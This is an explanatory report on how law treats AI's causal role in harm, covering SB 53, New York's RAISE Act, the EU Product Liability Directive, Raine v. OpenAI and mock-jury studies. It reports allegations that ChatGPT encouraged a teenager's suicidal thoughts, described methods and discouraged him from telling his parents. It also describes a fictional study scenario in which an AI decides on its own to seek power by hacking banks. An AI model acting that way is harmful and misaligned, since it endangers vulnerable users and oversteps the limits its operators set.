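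Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 10% chance of making its virus from public sources and a 40% chance with any one of the five chatbots. Removing one chatbot leaves the chance at 40%, but removing all five lowers it to 10%. AI's attributable fraction is therefore 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75%. SB 53 requires each company to plan for that 75%. Under the "marginal risk" clause in OpenAI's framework, by contrast, a rival's dangerous model raises the baseline for judging how much risk OpenAI's model adds.

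The phrase "substantially similar form" will be harder to apply. A chatbot might collect facts scattered across fifty papers and then explain why an experiment failed. That advice may not be public, even though every fact it draws on is. The trial of 153 novices, which found no clear advantage for AI, made roughly the right comparison because one group had only the internet.

The definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This adds little to the main definition, but it makes clear that a model's presence in a chain of programs is not enough. SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for a material contribution.

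According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators added the exemption for public information while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### New York adopts the same words

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, started with a stricter test. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, earlier wording would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in causing it. The amended act drops both phrases and uses California's definition.

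The change matters most for rare disasters. In the invented figures for a deliberate epidemic, the ten-year risk was 3% with today's AI and 1% with the AI of 2020. An event with a 3% chance is not a probable consequence, even though two-thirds of the risk comes from AI. Read literally, the old phrase required something like a high probability of sufficiency, which an AI model will almost never have. "Substantial factor" is much closer to "materially contribute", and a court might well treat the two alike.

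### Duties to plan and report

Neither definition entitles a victim to damages. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. In both states, the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $3 million for repeat violations.

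A developer that planned and reported properly could therefore contribute to a disaster without owing a penalty under either law, while a developer that failed to publish its plan could owe a penalty even if nobody was hurt. Victims have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, though they might use a published plan as evidence that the company had foreseen the danger.

A loose causal test is easier to justify for planning than for damages. If the definition covers a risk that AI barely affects, the company writes a few unnecessary pages, whereas the same mistake by a court could cost it billions. Judge Weinstein made a similar distinction between regulators and plaintiffs in the Agent Orange litigation.

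Reporting is more awkward, because the developer has to judge its own product's role in the harm. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, so the company must judge whether its model materially contributed within 15 days of discovering the incident. Another kind is loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". A single injury is enough, but "causing" sounds stricter than materially contributing.

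These reports are of little use for resolving forecasting questions because California exempts them from its public records law and, from 2027, will publish only anonymized totals.

### The Binance theft under SB 53

The $6.3 billion Binance theft was about six times SB 53's threshold. The law counts intangible property, so cryptocurrency should qualify. Even the roughly $3.45 billion that the industry had not frozen or intercepted by 3 November is well above the threshold.

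The other requirements are harder to meet. The hijacked AI tool would have to run on a frontier model, but an internal company tool might use a smaller one. Theft by a model counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here the hackers were apparently directing it. SB 53 doesn't specify whose oversight matters, but hackers who steer a tool toward its target are overseeing it in the ordinary sense. "Evading control" is also a poor fit, because the hackers took control from Binance rather than the model escaping it.

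The tool materially contributed if it got the hackers into systems they could not otherwise have reached. If it only saved them a few hours, the theft depended mostly on the malware and stolen credentials, and the exclusion for combinations with other software would probably apply. The theft would therefore probably not count, mainly because of who controlled the tool rather than how much difference it made.

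The same wording would probably give these results elsewhere:

| Event | Does it count? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| The imagined epidemic | Yes | Expert-level help with a biological weapon, unless similar advice was public |
| The strike on the school in Minab | No | People appear to have approved the target |
| A market crash that AI trading models amplify | No | Ordinary trading is neither theft nor a cyberattack |
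| 60 suicides after separate conversations with a chatbot | No | No single incident, and not a listed kind |

The last row leaves out the harm at issue in most families' current lawsuits against AI companies. The single-incident requirement also excludes Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, at least until the final cyberattack.

### European rules on proof

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies strictly liable for defective products, so victims can claim compensation without proving carelessness. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. In a study of mock juries, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products.

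A European victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Article 10 of the directive makes this easier by telling courts what to presume:

| What has been established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence when required to | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
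| An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last will probably matter most for AI, since an outsider can rarely show why a model gave a particular answer. Under it, once the victim shows that a causal link is likely and that full proof is excessively difficult, the company must prove that its product did not cause the harm.

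This changes who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but not the probability of causation. The American program for nuclear weapons workers does something similar by using the top of the range of estimates. The European rule is less favorable to claimants, because wide uncertainty is not enough without some evidence that causation is likely.

The directive also prevents a company from paying less because a third party's act contributed to the damage, though it may pay less if the victim was partly at fault. In the imagined epidemic, the attackers' decision to release the virus would not by itself reduce what the developer owed. The victims would still need to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect was a cause of the damage. Binance could not claim under these rules, because only natural persons can.

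Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) suggests a narrower rule for the United States. If an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume a defect, and the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the system caused the harm, which may be the hardest part of the lawsuits over suicide.

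### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they believe ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) adds an allegation that ChatGPT offered to help draft a suicide note. The family is suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

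The family's argument needs a baseline, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) points to a good one. OpenAI had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The jury could therefore compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had chosen to make ChatGPT stop such conversations, instead of imagining a world without chatbots.

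OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT did not cause the death. Its arguments are relevant to different tests of causation.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Such a history would raise p0, the risk without the chatbot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a teenager with this history had a 2% risk of suicide over those months without the chatbot and 5% with it. If the chatbot could only raise the risk, the probability of necessity would be 60%, even though he was already in danger. If the risk without the chatbot was 4%, it would be only 20%. An earlier history of suicidal thoughts therefore weakens the family's case but can't settle it.

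Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that people he trusted ignored his cries for help. If they did, that is another possible but-for cause of his death, but it doesn't rule out ChatGPT, just as smoking doesn't rule out asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. The two causes are harder to separate if, as alleged, ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to his parents.

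OpenAI also argues that Adam's misuse of the platform caused his actions, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). This is mainly an argument about proximate cause. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions. The family can answer that the law shouldn't treat an act as independent if the product encouraged it.

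OpenAI's best-known point is that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That is evidence that the safeguards worked to some extent. But it may also help the family's case, because each time ChatGPT responded to signs of danger, it had an opportunity to end the conversation.

No jury had decided the case by 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. In February, the San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases be coordinated (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In July, lawyers expected about two dozen suits to grow to at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, the judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team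 for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December, there were 33 coordinated suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of ChatGPT's overall effect on suicide. Hilbert puts its weekly users at 900 million. At roughly the world average of nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 81,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A 1% change in either direction would mean about 800 more or fewer deaths a year, which would be very hard to detect. A jury deciding one case can read the user's chats and doesn't need to know the total effect.

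### Other chatbot lawsuits

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. According to Hilbert, the judge treated the chatbot as a product and was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that its output was speech. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

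A single event can also raise more than one causal question. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself. A federal judge let the suit continue alongside related state cases because those cases would not resolve every claim. ChatGPT might have been a but-for cause of both deaths, one or neither. The mother had not chosen to use it, so the argument that the victim misused the product would not apply to her.

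In the suit closest to the imagined epidemic, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. This defense could succeed even if the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT.

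### What jurors do with the AI's share

Nguyen and colleagues tested how ordinary people divide fault in such cases. They gave each of 199 Americans two of four short stories about accidental harm from generative AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Each participant acted as a juror and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system.

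Of the 190 participants who passed the checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI most often in stories where the company had also contributed to the harm. About 40% of answers on the leaked manuscript story gave the AI some fault, compared with about 10% on the weight-loss plan story.

A real court couldn't use such a verdict, because an AI system is not a legal person and has no money. The researchers therefore asked participants to divide the fault again, leaving out the AI. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both. If the AI were treated like an employee, its share might be expected to go to the company, because an employer usually has to answer for an employee's fault.

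Some of this is just arithmetic, since removing one share from a total of 100% raises the others. But in 26 of 95 answers, the share of the victim or the user rose by more than that. Three participants had all given the victim 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Their second answers would have very different effects on a victim who lost $100,000 and could collect only from the company:

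| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Company pays under proportional liability | Company pays under joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share goes to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Victim and user take on more | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. That would protect victims when the user has no money, but a victim who is assigned some of the AI's fault would still lose some compensation. Jurors might change their findings to avoid a rule they disliked, but study participants rarely moved a percentage of fault across a legal threshold after learning the threshold's financial effect.

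Hilbert would assign no share of the fault to the AI. He argues that people choose every system's objective, training data and use, so its share always belongs to somebody. A judge could explain this to jurors before they first divide the fault, but they would still have to decide how much belongs to the developer, the deployer or the user. Hilbert would assign more to those who intended or could foresee that kind of harm.

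How lawyers describe the AI may matter as much as what it did. In the fictional bank theft that Carro and Lagnado used, participants rated the user 51 out of 100 as a cause when the AI chose to hack the accounts. Another version divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. A different group then rated the user only 25, the model 69 and the tool 78, although the user had made the same request. Describing the software's parts separately might therefore help a user's defense.

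Making the AI more independent had little effect on its rating. When the AI decided by itself to seek power and hacked the banks to get money, participants rated it 78, about the same as when the user had asked for money. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as an important cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, particularly when the user had made only the innocent request, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

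These were short online tasks with fictional facts, while real jurors hear evidence and discuss it together. Still, a court could reduce the influence of such details by asking jurors, in this order, whether the harm would have happened with a safer design, whether the company was careless, and how to divide the fault.

Panels that resolve forecasting questions have more freedom because they can name AI as a cause without making anyone pay. But their verdicts could still depend on who sits on the panel. Suppose five people drawn from the mock jurors voted on whether the AI shared the fault for the leaked manuscript, and each had a 40% chance of saying yes. Given the same facts, a majority would say yes about 32% of the time, and at least one person would about 92% of the time.

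Experts who can see the evidence should agree more often. A question writer can help them by asking how likely the event would have been with a specific alternative, such as the same chatbot with better safeguards, instead of asking whether AI was "responsible". The writer should also fix the list of possible causes in advance, so that describing one AI system as two components can't change the answer.

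### Compensation funds

Lawsuits take years and may end in a settlement that leaves causation undecided. Hilbert suggests that pooled funds could pay victims alongside ordinary lawsuits, and gives several American precedents. A tax on each vaccine dose pays for vaccine injuries, with presumptions of causation that the other side can rebut. Nuclear operators contribute to a common insurance pool. The Superfund law makes those who contributed to a site's pollution pay for its cleanup, and requires them to prove it if they claim to owe less.

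About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund for AI harms could also pay claims without resolving every dispute about causation, but its payment rule would determine how many mistakes it made.

Suppose 100 families each lose $1 million, and there is a 40% chance that any given loss would not have happened without an AI model. AI is then responsible for about $40 million in total, but nobody can tell which families it harmed.

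| Rule | Each family receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $0 | $0 |
| Presumed causation that nobody can rebut | $1 million | $100 million |
| Payment in proportion to probability | $400,000 | $40 million |

Only the proportional rule gets the total right, but it gives every family the wrong amount and requires estimating the probability for each one. The presumption is simpler, but it makes the industry pay for about 60 losses it did not cause.

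A flat levy on AI use would also do little to encourage safety. A developer with good safeguards would pay as much per conversation as one with none, and market-share liability has the same weakness. The fund could charge careless companies more, but it would then have to find out which models were causing harm, which is the problem it was meant to avoid.

A fund for vaccine injuries is also much easier to administer. A nurse records which dose a patient received and when, and the program lists injuries that typically follow within a certain time. A person who follows bad medical advice from a friend may not know that the friend got it from a chatbot. In the imagined epidemic, someone who died after reading posts against masks would leave even less evidence of what influenced them.

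A catastrophe could also exhaust the fund. The vaccine program pays $250,000 for a death. Paying that for each of the 200,000 deaths in the imagined epidemic would cost $50 billion, or 50 years of contributions if the industry paid in $1 billion a year. American nuclear law deals with this problem by capping the industry's liability, which leaves losses above the cap to victims or taxpayers.

If the fund paid for every harm in which AI played some part, it would gradually become general disaster insurance. Limiting it to the incidents listed in SB 53 would prevent that, but would exclude the families now suing OpenAI in San Francisco.
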